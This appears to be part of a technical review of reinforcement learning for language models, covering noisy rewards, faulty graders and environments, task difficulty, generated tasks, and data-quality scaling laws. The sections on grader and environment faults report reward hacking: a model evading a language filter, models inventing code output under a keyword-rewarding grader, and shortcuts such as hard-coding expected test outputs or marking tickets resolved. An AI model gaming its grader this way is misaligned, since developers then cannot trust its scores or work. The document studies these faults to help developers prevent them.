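With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, a score of 1 becomes 1.29 and a score of 0 becomes −0.14. A right answer gets a score of 1 in 80% of cases, so its corrected score averages $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$. A wrong answer's corrected score averages 0.

Standard GRPO cancels this adjustment, because subtracting one constant from every score and dividing by another doesn't change the advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be with clean scores, or use Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by it. The table shows percentage accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO and artificial noise.

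| Model and test | False positives / false negatives | Clean scores | Noisy | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

With real scoring models in place of artificial noise, the correction added up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

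Llama-3.2-1B did better when trained with the correction than with clean scores. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation may be that it strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. They use one pair of error rates for all problems, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, here 1.43, which does not separate true scores from false ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. A developer might get the same benefit by tuning the penalty or the learning rate.

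The method also rests on strong assumptions. Scores must be 0 or 1, the two error rates must add up to less than 100%, and the developer must know them. The chance of a grading error can depend only on whether the answer is right, not on anything else in the response. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates from 20% of the training data, for which they had the true answers. They made the wrong examples by changing numbers or adding bugs, but a model's own mistakes may be more plausible, and the grader may accept them more often. Zhu and Kang found that a related correction from Cai and colleagues did not repair the damage from wrong answer keys.

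### Errors that the model can learn

Random errors average out because they don't depend on what the model writes. If a grader flips 20% of all scores, no kind of wrong answer earns more false rewards than another, and correct answers still earn the most over many attempts. Persistent errors depend on the content of the response. If a grader accepts every response that contains a certain word, responses with that word always score 1, and training makes the word more common.

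The error rate at the start of training is a poor measure of such a fault. Suppose that a model solves 20% of its problems and uses the word in 5% of its responses. The grader then accepts all right answers and only 5% of wrong ones. If these errors were random, we would expect the model to learn almost normally. But the grader always accepts responses with the word and accepts only 20% of the others, so the word spreads until the grader accepts nearly everything. At that point, all the responses in each group get the same reward, and the model stops learning.

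Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of grader errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true score. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for up to 500 steps on new problems, introducing one fault at a time into the grader. With a perfect grader, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Fault in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
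|---|---|
| Flips some scores at random | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | much slower learning, then recovery |
| Accepts answers close to the true value | stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | falls to near zero |

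The persistent false negatives did limited damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the grader rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that misled the language detector. A model has nothing to learn from when it cannot avoid the false negatives, for example when the grader rejects every answer in one subject.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because each word came with different behaviour. Models trained on "Certainly" opened with it and then worked through the sum as usual. Those trained on "python" wrote code that they could not run and made up its output, and one gave −33.05 for the sum above, which equals 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average advantage that responses containing a phrase would have under a perfect grader. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, and common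 phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average disappeared before they could do harm. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more often right when it wrote Python, so whether this behaviour helps or harms can depend on the model.

A grader with a lower error rate can even give a worse result. When the grader accepted answers within a fixed distance on either side of the true value, the models' accuracy levelled off. When it accepted answers within that distance on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models' final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues believe that the one-sided fault taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

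Using a perfect grader for one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into slower learning, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. The models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct working. These results are encouraging for developers who can afford occasional expert checks, though the experiments covered only one arithmetic task with deliberately introduced faults.

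The runs in which models graded the code may show the same process in a less artificial setting. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reached 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model predicted whether its code would pass the tests and 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model did, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards. With the smaller grader, the model's true score peaked early, then fell while the grader's scores kept rising. Its best score was also well below the 0.817 that Qwen3-8B reached with 40% of groups flipped at random. Both graders accepted over 90% of the right programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong programs relative to right ones. Each grader had only one run, and each judged a different model's output, so the comparison does not show which property of the grader mattered.

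### Faults in the environment

In longer tasks, the model acts inside an environment, such as a copy of a website or a customer database, and faults in that software also produce wrong scores. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes common faults, drawing on years of reading training logs, including while working on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models.

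| Fault | What happens | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Under heavy load, a sales database returns records that are minutes old, so sensible actions score badly | to avoid the correct procedure and send routine emails |
| Tickets marked resolved | The score rises when a support ticket's status changes, whether or not the customer's problem is fixed | to click "resolve" at once |
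| Weak tests | The score depends only on passing tests that the model can read | to write the expected outputs into the code |
| Silent timeouts | A slow request returns a default value instead of an error | that requests always work, so it never retries |
| Leftover data | One attempt's changes remain when the next one starts | habits based on rewards for things it did not do |

Most of these faults are persistent, even when they look random. The stale database fails only under load, but it mainly hurts agents that work correctly, updating a record and then relying on it. The ticket and test faults reward a shortcut every time. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned resistance to such shortcuts more than any other quality. One interviewee described models that find the solution to a programming task in later versions of the same code. Another complained that many copied websites are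 too buggy to be useful.

Auriel W's rule, based on experience rather than an experiment, is that if the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail, the developer should repair it before looking for faults in the model. This limit is much stricter than the 20% of flipped groups that lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' model by less than a point, but the two numbers describe different errors. If 5% of attempts fail independently, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one affected rollout. If the environment also fails more often on certain actions, the model learns to avoid them. Auriel W recommends that the software stop with an error as soon as something breaks, and that developers remove the affected attempts before the update, because otherwise a crash counts as a wrong answer.

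## Which reinforcement learning tasks teach, and how many are needed

A model may learn nothing from a task even if the answer key and grader are correct. GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, so a task produces an update only when some rollouts succeed and others fail.

### The chance of a mixed group

If the model's pass rate on a task is $q$ and its $G$ rollouts are independent, they all succeed with probability $q^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-q)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

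$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - q^G - (1-q)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

A task that the model solves 98% of the time produces mixed groups, which contain both successful and failed attempts, as rarely as one it solves 2% of the time. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that a task needs a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%. At a 3% pass rate, 39% of groups of 16 attempts are mixed, as are 86% of groups of 64.

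Larger groups of rollouts are more likely to include a rare success, but each rollout adds less to the update. Bay and Yearick derived that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.12 for one success in 64. At a pass rate of 2%, the average standard deviation over all groups, including those whose rollouts all get the same score, is 0.07 with 16 rollouts and 0.11 with 64. Four times as much computing therefore makes the average update about 1.6 times as large.

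Developers use the same reasoning to filter tasks before training. The 16-attempt filter of Rahman and colleagues removes the impossible problems, but it also removes 72% of problems with a 2% pass rate, because all 16 attempts at such a problem usually fail. A developer would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Matching difficulty to the model

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write programming problems and attempt each one 32 times. They kept the problems with pass rates between 0.01 and 0.97, meaning those it solved at least once and failed at least once. However, the models they trained had 8 or 32 billion parameters, and the filter does not show which problems those models would sometimes solve and sometimes fail.

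They then sorted problems into easy, medium and hard and trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 problems from one level at a time. Easy problems gave the fastest early gains. Medium problems gave equal or better results overall, and better results on the medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench. The model learned much more slowly from hard problems, because it rarely solved them, and it ended with lower scores on LiveCodeBench. In an even mix of the three levels, the easy problems dominated the training.

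Pass rates also rise as the model learns, so a set that starts at the right difficulty becomes too easy. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, adjust the difficulty during training. Each of their environments is a program that writes any number of problems of one kind and grades the answers, and a setting such as the length of a list controls the difficulty $d$. After each step, the program updates it:

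$$d_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(d_t + \beta\,(\text{acc}_t - \tau),\ 0,\ D\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_t$ is the share of rollouts that succeeded, $\tau$ is the target share, $\beta$ sets how quickly $d$ adjusts, and the clip keeps $d$ between 0 and the highest level, $D$. If the target is 50% and the model solves 75%, the next problems are harder. Levels are whole numbers, so at $d=2.3$ the program writes 30% of problems at level 3 and 70% at level 2.

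The model trains on 64 environments at a time. The program swaps out an environment if its difficulty has not risen in the last ten steps, if the model has failed every problem in it for five steps in a row, or if it has stayed at the highest difficulty level for five steps. Swapped-out environments go back into the pool, since the model may be able to learn from them later. Qwen3-4B did worse when the team removed either the difficulty control or the swapping.

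Researchers disagree about the best order of difficulty. Sancaktar and colleagues found that moving from easy to hard problems gave fast gains but weaker results on harder tests, and that starting with medium problems worked better. Starting with the hardest made results vary much more between runs. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters as agents in five environments, including a web shop and a simulated household. They recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, but that order gave the highest overall score in only five of their ten comparisons, often by a point or two. Their hard tasks were also within the models' ability, as the untrained 3B model solved 8.0% of those in the household.

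### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues tested how small the training set can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill a batch. The model generated eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 rollouts per step.

One of their problems concerns the wind on a sail. The pressure $P$ is proportional to the area $A$ and the cube of the wind speed $V$, so $P = kAV^3$. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the task is to find the speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first case gives $k = 1/256$, and the second gives $V^3 = 2{,}048$, so the speed is about 12.70, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8. If the grader accepts only 12.8,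 about 41% of groups of eight answers would include both accepted and rejected ones, so the model had plenty to learn from at the start.

| Training problems | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| One geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both of these | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6 | 35.9 |

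Training on the geometry problem also raised the model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. A larger model gained slightly more from additional problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.4% on the mathematics tests before training, 40.2% after training on the sail problem, 42.5% with 16 problems and 42.8% with all 1,209. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less with any set, from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with 1,209. Rahman and colleagues, who compared 8 problems with 2,048, also found that Qwen models needed very few problems.

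Training on one problem saves no computing. In the sail run, the MATH-500 score peaked at step 1,860, after 1.9 million attempts at the same question, while in the run on 1,209 problems it peaked at step 1,160. Choosing the problem also took computing, because Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied over time. But the ranking mattered little, since 12 of the 14 problems they trained on individually raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never matched their answer keys, because one key was wrong and the other problem was too hard.

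The model's accuracy on the sail problem, its only training problem, approached 100% within 100 steps, yet its average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By the rule for mixed groups, learning should stop once the model always solves the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to the entropy bonus, a term in the loss that favours spreading probability over more possible words. The bonus keeps the answers varied, so the model still makes occasional mistakes. At a pass rate of 99%, about 10 of the 128 groups in a step are still mixed, and a single failure among eight rollouts gets an advantage of −2.65. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into correct working mixed with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems stayed normal.

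### How much of the gain is format

Most of the improvement from training on one problem has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the model put a final answer in a box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and about 40% of the responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained the model with a score of 1 for any answer that the grading program could read, right or wrong. This raised the MATH-500 score to 65.4%, achieving 80% of the gain from training on the sail problem with its answer key. Across the six tests, it achieved two thirds of the gain. The entropy bonus alone, without any scores, brought the model to 63.4% on MATH-500 in 20 steps.

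Training on the single problems that gave gains of about 28 points therefore helped no more than rewarding format alone. The better single problems added seven or eight points beyond that on MATH-500, and the 1,209 problems added about as much beyond their own format-only run. The evidence that one problem can replace a thousand comes from these smaller gains.

The format comparison also helps interpret the team's experiments with wrong keys. The team corrupted a share of the 1,209 keys by adding or subtracting a number up to 10 or changing the sign. The last column shows each result minus the 28.7% average that the model reached with format scores on the same problems.

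| Wrong keys | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six tests (%) | Points above format-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.6 | 35.9 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 71.8 | 34.6 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 67.8 | 31.2 | 2.5 |

The run with 90% wrong answer keys kept about three quarters of the gain measured from the untrained model, but about a third of the gain measured from format-only training. It also did worse than the run on the sail problem alone, although it had about 120 correct keys. Wang and colleagues describe RLVR as partially robust to wrong labels, but the test used random errors, which do less harm than keys that match the model's own mistakes.

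Their test with wrong keys for the sail problem shows that difference. Training with the correct key, 12.7, gave 73.4% on MATH-500, close to the 74.8% with 12.8. These are the best scores at any point in training, so they are slightly higher than those above. When the key was a six-digit number that the model never guessed, the score was 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone. When the key was 4, which the untrained model sometimes gave as its answer, the score was 57.0%. The model learned to match that key, so it trained on a false answer for the rest of the run.

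### More problems of the same kind

Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 and on 81,000 real coding problems. Both runs levelled off early, and the larger set did not help in proportion to its size. They then added 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones and kept the number of training steps the same. The model scored higher on LiveCodeBench than it had with the 25,000 real problems alone, and higher on most of the benchmark's measures than it had with 81,000. The same addition helped Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B in both programming and mathematics, but left Qwen3-8B's mathematics scores unchanged or slightly lower.

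The synthetic problems were all induction problems, in which the model writes a function that fits example inputs and outputs. The real problems were contest questions. The benefit may therefore come from adding a new kind of task rather than more problems.

The team tested this directly with a fixed total of 20,000 synthetic problems. One set contained only induction problems. The other had 5,000 of each of four kinds:

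- Induction: write the function from examples.
- Abduction: find an input that gives a stated output.
- Deduction: work out the output for a given input.
- Fuzzing: find an input that makes a program fail its test.

With Qwen3-8B, the varied set gave higher scores in mathematics. In programming, it gave a higher pass@10 but slightly lower average accuracy. With both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the 20,000 varied problems also gave better results than 25,000 real ones in mathematics and on pass@10 in programming. The Qwen3 results are firmer than most in this area because each setting had three runs.

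### More environments

Other teams have had language models write whole environments. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments while keeping the total at about 16,000 problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks in logic and common sense. Before this training, the model scored 65.9%.

| Environments | Problems from each | BBH (%) |
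|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

The run with 400 environments did best, but 100 did worse than 25, so the choice of environments or chance can change the result by at least a point or two. Even 25 environments gave more than half of the largest gain. The training data is also partly related to BBH, because He and colleagues found topics for the environments by showing a language model one problem from each BBH task and asking it for keywords. A larger sample of environments probably covers more of those topics.

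*SCALER* compared 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and average accuracy rose with each increase. The full system did only slightly better than training on 7,500 ordinary mathematics problems from MATH. The 4B model averaged 54.3% over five tests with SCALER and 52.0% with MATH, up from 35.9% before training. For the 1.7B model, the scores were 40.2%, 38.9% and 25.7%. The fixed MATH problems thus gave about nine tenths of the improvement. These were base models without instruction training, so some of the improvement in every run probably came from learning the answer format.

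Instead of writing more environments, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, chain existing ones together. If one environment turns a list into a sorted list and another turns a list into a number, the output of the first can be the input of the second. They present the chains in four ways:

- The model works through the steps in order and earns credit for the longest correct run from the start.
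- It solves several unrelated problems in one response.
- It gets the steps in scrambled order, with the starting and final values, and has to find the order.
- It does the same with false steps mixed in.

The table gives average scores, in per cent, across tests of programming, logic, long documents, instruction following and mathematics. All the trained versions of a model were trained on the same number of problems and for the same number of steps.

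| Model | Untrained | 50 separate | 300 separate | 50 chained | 300 chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | – | 48.8 | 50.2 | 51.3 |

For Qwen3-4B, using six times as many separate environments added only 0.2 points, while using six times as many chained ones added 1.1. Chaining 50 environments gave better results than using 300 separately. Xiang and colleagues also found that training scores were a poor guide to test scores. The model trained on separate environments scored higher throughout training, but its test average levelled off at about 50.5%, while that of the model trained on chained environments kept rising.

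Chains can become too long. Average test scores for chains of two to six steps were 50.8%, 50.7%, 51.0%, 51.2% and 50.7%, too close to identify a best length. But the scores within a group varied less for longer chains, as expected when most rollouts fail. Qwen3-4B almost never solved the problems with false steps, so the team left them out of its training.

In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SFT followed by GRPO to train agents that use software tools. Scores on a test of multi-step tool use rose as the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. The team sees diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain from the second even without diminishing returns.

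In their comparison with two other datasets, the number of environments did not predict the result. The table gives averages over four benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, which scored 24.1% before training.

| Dataset | Environments | Training tasks | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 |

These datasets also differ in task type, training method and tools, so the comparison cannot show why the smallest one was best.

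### Gains inside and outside the training environment

In most of these tests, as in the training tasks, the model reads a question, writes its reasoning and gives an answer. Agents also have to adapt to new kinds of action and feedback, and their gains carry over much less. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one environment and tested them in all five. The table gives the change in score in percentage points, first in the training environment and then averaged over the other four.

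| Trained in | 3B, same | 3B, others | 7B, same | 7B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving in a grid) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

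Training raises scores in the training environment by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model, but in other environments by only 3.3 and 3.4 points. Training transfers better between related environments. For example, training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search bar.

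Training on one task can also lower a model's score on another. Training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%, though it raised the 3B model's from 15.3% to 28.4%. Xi and colleagues explain the drop by saying that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent learned to rely on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide. This doesn't explain why the 3B model improved.

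Training in several environments partly solves this problem. A 7B agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score stayed at 86%. Training on all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them. A developer can therefore add environments without the agent losing much of what it has learned, but the agent improves mostly in the environments it has trained in.

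The same gap appears on a smaller scale in programming. Sancaktar and colleagues built 1,012 chains, each with an easy, a medium and a hard problem on the same theme, such as compass bearings. Qwen3-8B became better at solving the medium and hard training problems when trained on these chains than when trained on unrelated problems of equal difficulty, but its benchmark results were nearly the same.

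### Checking generated tasks

Many tasks written by language models are unusable, and the teams that generate them discard around half. He et al. started from about 100 keywords and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write eight environments for each, roughly 800 in all. The same model then reviewed them in two stages. It first checked the code to confirm that either the grader verifies solutions by its own calculation instead of comparing them with a stored answer, or the task is easy for a program and hard by hand. It then checked sample questions for missing information and loopholes. Each environment that failed got one revision.

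In a final test, the model attempted problems at five difficulty levels. The team kept an environment only if the success rate fell significantly as the level rose, which removed environments that were trivial or impossible at every level. Together, the checks removed about 48% of the environments and left 418.

One advantage of generated graders is that a model can often write a correct grader for a problem it cannot solve. When He and colleagues instead trained a model with answer keys that Claude had worked out by its own reasoning, it scored 68.8% on BBH, compared with 75.2% with the generated graders. On a harder version of the benchmark, the two methods gave almost the same score.

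*SCALER* built its environments from existing contest problems for which correct programs are available. Of the 4,973 problems left after filtering for those with a single correct answer, 2,739 (55%) became environments. For each input generator, several correct programs had to agree on the answers to the generated inputs, and repeatedly generated inputs of the same size had to give sufficiently varied answers.

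An example from their paper shows what such checks can miss. The original problem gives a list of numbers and lets the solver reverse the signs of some numbers at the start and end of the list to maximize the sum. The printed generator draws only positive numbers, from 1 to 99, so the best choice is to change nothing, and the problem becomes simple addition. All correct programs would agree on the answer, and different lists would give different sums, so both checks could pass. The printed code may be a simplified version of the code in use, but the fault is easy to make and hard to detect automatically.

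*ENVFACTORY* uses one agent to write the software for tool environments and another to test it. The tests check that the tools run, that they match their descriptions and that each action changes the database correctly. When a test fails, the first agent receives an error report and revises the software, until everything passes or it reaches the revision limit. These tests would catch several of the environment faults that Auriel W describes, though perhaps not those that appear only under heavy load.

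Feedback on difficulty also reduces the number of unusable problems. In Sancaktar and colleagues' method, GPT-OSS-120B writes a problem, receives its pass rate and some sample solutions, and then writes a harder or easier version, for up to six rounds. One problem was to count the dice combinations that give a certain total. Its pass rate fell from 87.5% to 25% after the model limited the number of dice. The method produced about four times as many usable problems as the same number of independent attempts.

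### Whether expensive tasks pay

The price of 200 to 2,000 dollars per task that Barber and Denain report is only part of the cost, because the developer also pays for the rollouts. Mechanize, a company that sells reinforcement learning tasks, estimates that developers spend about 2,400 dollars on computing for each task. A cheap task then costs 2,600 dollars in total and an expensive one 4,400 dollars:

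$$\frac{2{,}000 + 2{,}400}{200 + 2{,}400} \approx 1.7$$

If this is right, a task at ten times the price is worth buying if it teaches more than 1.7 times as much. With a million dollars, a developer could train on about 385 cheap tasks or 227 expensive ones. Even compared with free generated tasks, an expensive task would need to teach only 1.83 times as much.

The argument depends heavily on the computing estimate, which comes from a company that benefits from a high figure. With 240 dollars of computing per task, the expensive task would have to teach 5.1 times as much as the cheap one. The calculation also assumes that developers spend the same amount on computing for every task. A developer who drops tasks once all their groups are unanimous, as SCALER does with environments, would spend less on easy tasks, which are often the cheap ones.

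Experiments with synthetic tasks give little evidence that more expensive material teaches 1.8 times as much. In the *SCALER* experiments, the 4B model gained 18.3 points from automatically written environments and 17.6 from RLVE, a set written by people. The 1.7B model gained 14.4 and 12.1 points, respectively. In programming, Sancaktar and colleagues found that 20,000 varied synthetic problems worked as well as 25,000 real ones, or better, on most measures. Cheap tasks seem to be good enough for puzzles, mathematics and short programs, where a program can grade the answer.

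These results don't settle the question for the 2,000-dollar tasks, which often need realistic software and expert knowledge. No team compared such tasks with generated ones at equal total cost, and the trained models were much smaller than those of the companies that buy expensive tasks. The agent results are a reason to pay more when a developer needs a model to work in particular software. Agents gained 12 to 15 times as much in their training environment as in others, so a cheap task in the wrong environment may teach very little. However, the EnvFactory results suggest that automatic construction with careful testing can also work for software tools, at least for the business and everyday services that its 85 environments imitate.

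## Theories of when less data is better

A developer choosing between a small clean dataset and a large noisy one needs to know how much extra data compensates for a given loss of quality. Some mathematical theories quantify this, and others give conditions under which extra data cannot make up for bad data. Most of them describe learners far simpler than a language model, so their predictions need to be checked against the fine-tuning experiments.

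### Labels flipped at random

In the textbook case, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed in 1988, a model learns to sort items into two classes from labelled examples, and each label is flipped with probability $p$. If $p$ is below one half, the model can still find the right rule, but it needs about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many examples as it would with correct labels.

To see why, take a candidate rule that is wrong on a share $e$ of items. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is intact, or if the rule is right and the label has flipped. The share of disagreements is therefore

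$$e(1-p) + (1-e)p = p + e(1-2p)$$

Suppose a share $p$ of binary labels is flipped at random, and compare a perfect rule with one that is wrong on a share $e$ of items. The perfect rule disagrees with a share $p$ of the labels, and the noise shrinks the difference between the two rules from $e$ to $e(1-2p)$. At $p=0.4$, the perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 42%. The random error in an estimated share falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as many examples as with clean labels. At $p=0.2$, it takes 2.8 times as many as with clean labels.

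These factors leave out constants, but they apply to every learning method. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that even a learner on a quantum computer needs a number of examples that grows with $1/(1-2p)^2$. The rule for randomly inverted GRPO groups contains $1-2p$ without the square because it gives the average size of the update and leaves out its random variation.

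By the same rule, checking and correcting 1,000 labels at $p=0.4$ gives the learner as much information as buying 24,000 more noisy examples. Checking is therefore the cheaper way to get that information unless checking a label costs more than 24 times as much as buying a new example. At $p=0.2$, the limit is only about 1.8 times.

The assumptions are strict. The label flips must be independent of the item, and the learner must choose from a fixed set of rules that contains the right one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents a version in which the learner must also be given an upper limit on the noise rate. It does not need the exact rate, but a loose limit makes it require more examples than necessary.

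For language models, the restriction to two labels matters most. With two labels, every error supports the same wrong answer. With $K$ labels and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right label is more probable than each wrong one by $1-pK/(K-1)$. At $p=0.4$ this gap is 0.2 with two labels, 0.56 with ten, and almost 0.6 with the tens of thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary. If the number of examples needed still grew as the inverse square of the gap, 40% noise would multiply that number by 25 with two labels and by less than three with a full vocabulary.

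### Quality in scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of text. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, brought quality into it by replacing the number of tokens with "effective" tokens, which depend on how varied the text is and how much it resembles model output. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, use a single quality score $Q$ between 0 and 1:

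$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,Q^{-\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of data, and $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large $N$ and $D$ become. The other letters are fitted constants.

To fit them, the team trained small models on English–German translation and on ordinary web text. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the samples and defined $Q$ as the share left intact. They blanked out half of the tokens in each corrupted translation pair and replaced half of those in each corrupted web text with random ones. Each task had three data sizes, seven quality levels and three repeats, giving 63 runs per task. The fit gave $\beta=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.17$ for translation, and $\beta=0.396$ and $\gamma=0.401$ for web text.

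Two datasets give the same loss if $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}$ is equal, so a dataset of quality $Q$ has to be $Q^{-\gamma/\beta}$ times as large as a clean one to reach the same loss. If a quarter of the web texts are corrupted, this factor is $0.75^{-1.01}=1.34$, so it takes 1.34 billion tokens to match one billion clean ones. The table compares these factors with the textbook rule, treating the share of corrupted samples as the flip rate.

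| Share corrupted | Textbook rule | Web text | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 40% | 25 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| 50% | no number is enough | 2.02 | 1.62 |

Training on two billion tokens of web text, half of them corrupted, works as well as training on the one billion clean tokens alone, so the corrupted half neither helps nor hurts. In translation, a corrupted pair still helps about a quarter as much as a clean one.

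Subramanyam and colleagues describe the harm as milder still, because they compare the fitted $\gamma$ with theoretical exponents of 1 for measurement noise and 2 for flipped labels. But their own derivation applies those exponents to the effective number of examples, which the law then raises to the power $\beta$. The theoretical exponents should therefore be compared with $\gamma/\beta$, which is 1.01 for web text and 0.69 for translation. Web text matches the prediction for measurement noise, and only translation does better.

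The gap from the textbook rule has several likely causes. A corrupted sample keeps half of its tokens, so a set with 40% corrupted samples has only 20% corrupted tokens. Random tokens are also spread over the whole vocabulary, so they don't favor any one wrong answer. Subramanyam and colleagues add that language is redundant, so the remaining words still carry grammar and context, and that a translation pair with blanks still shows much of the alignment between the two languages. None of this would protect a model from repeated errors, such as a false claim that appears on thousands of pages.

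The team trained only one model size per task, so their suggestion that cleaner data can replace a larger model comes from the formula and not from a test.

A single quality score also cannot explain the results of *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026), in which the cleaner of two equally large datasets did not always give a lower loss. The team made 23 versions of a web collection by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text, and trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Cleaning changed every constant in the scaling law, including the exponents, so the loss curves of different versions cross. The method that works best for small models may therefore not be best for large ones, and the choice also depends on whether model size, data or computing is the limit.

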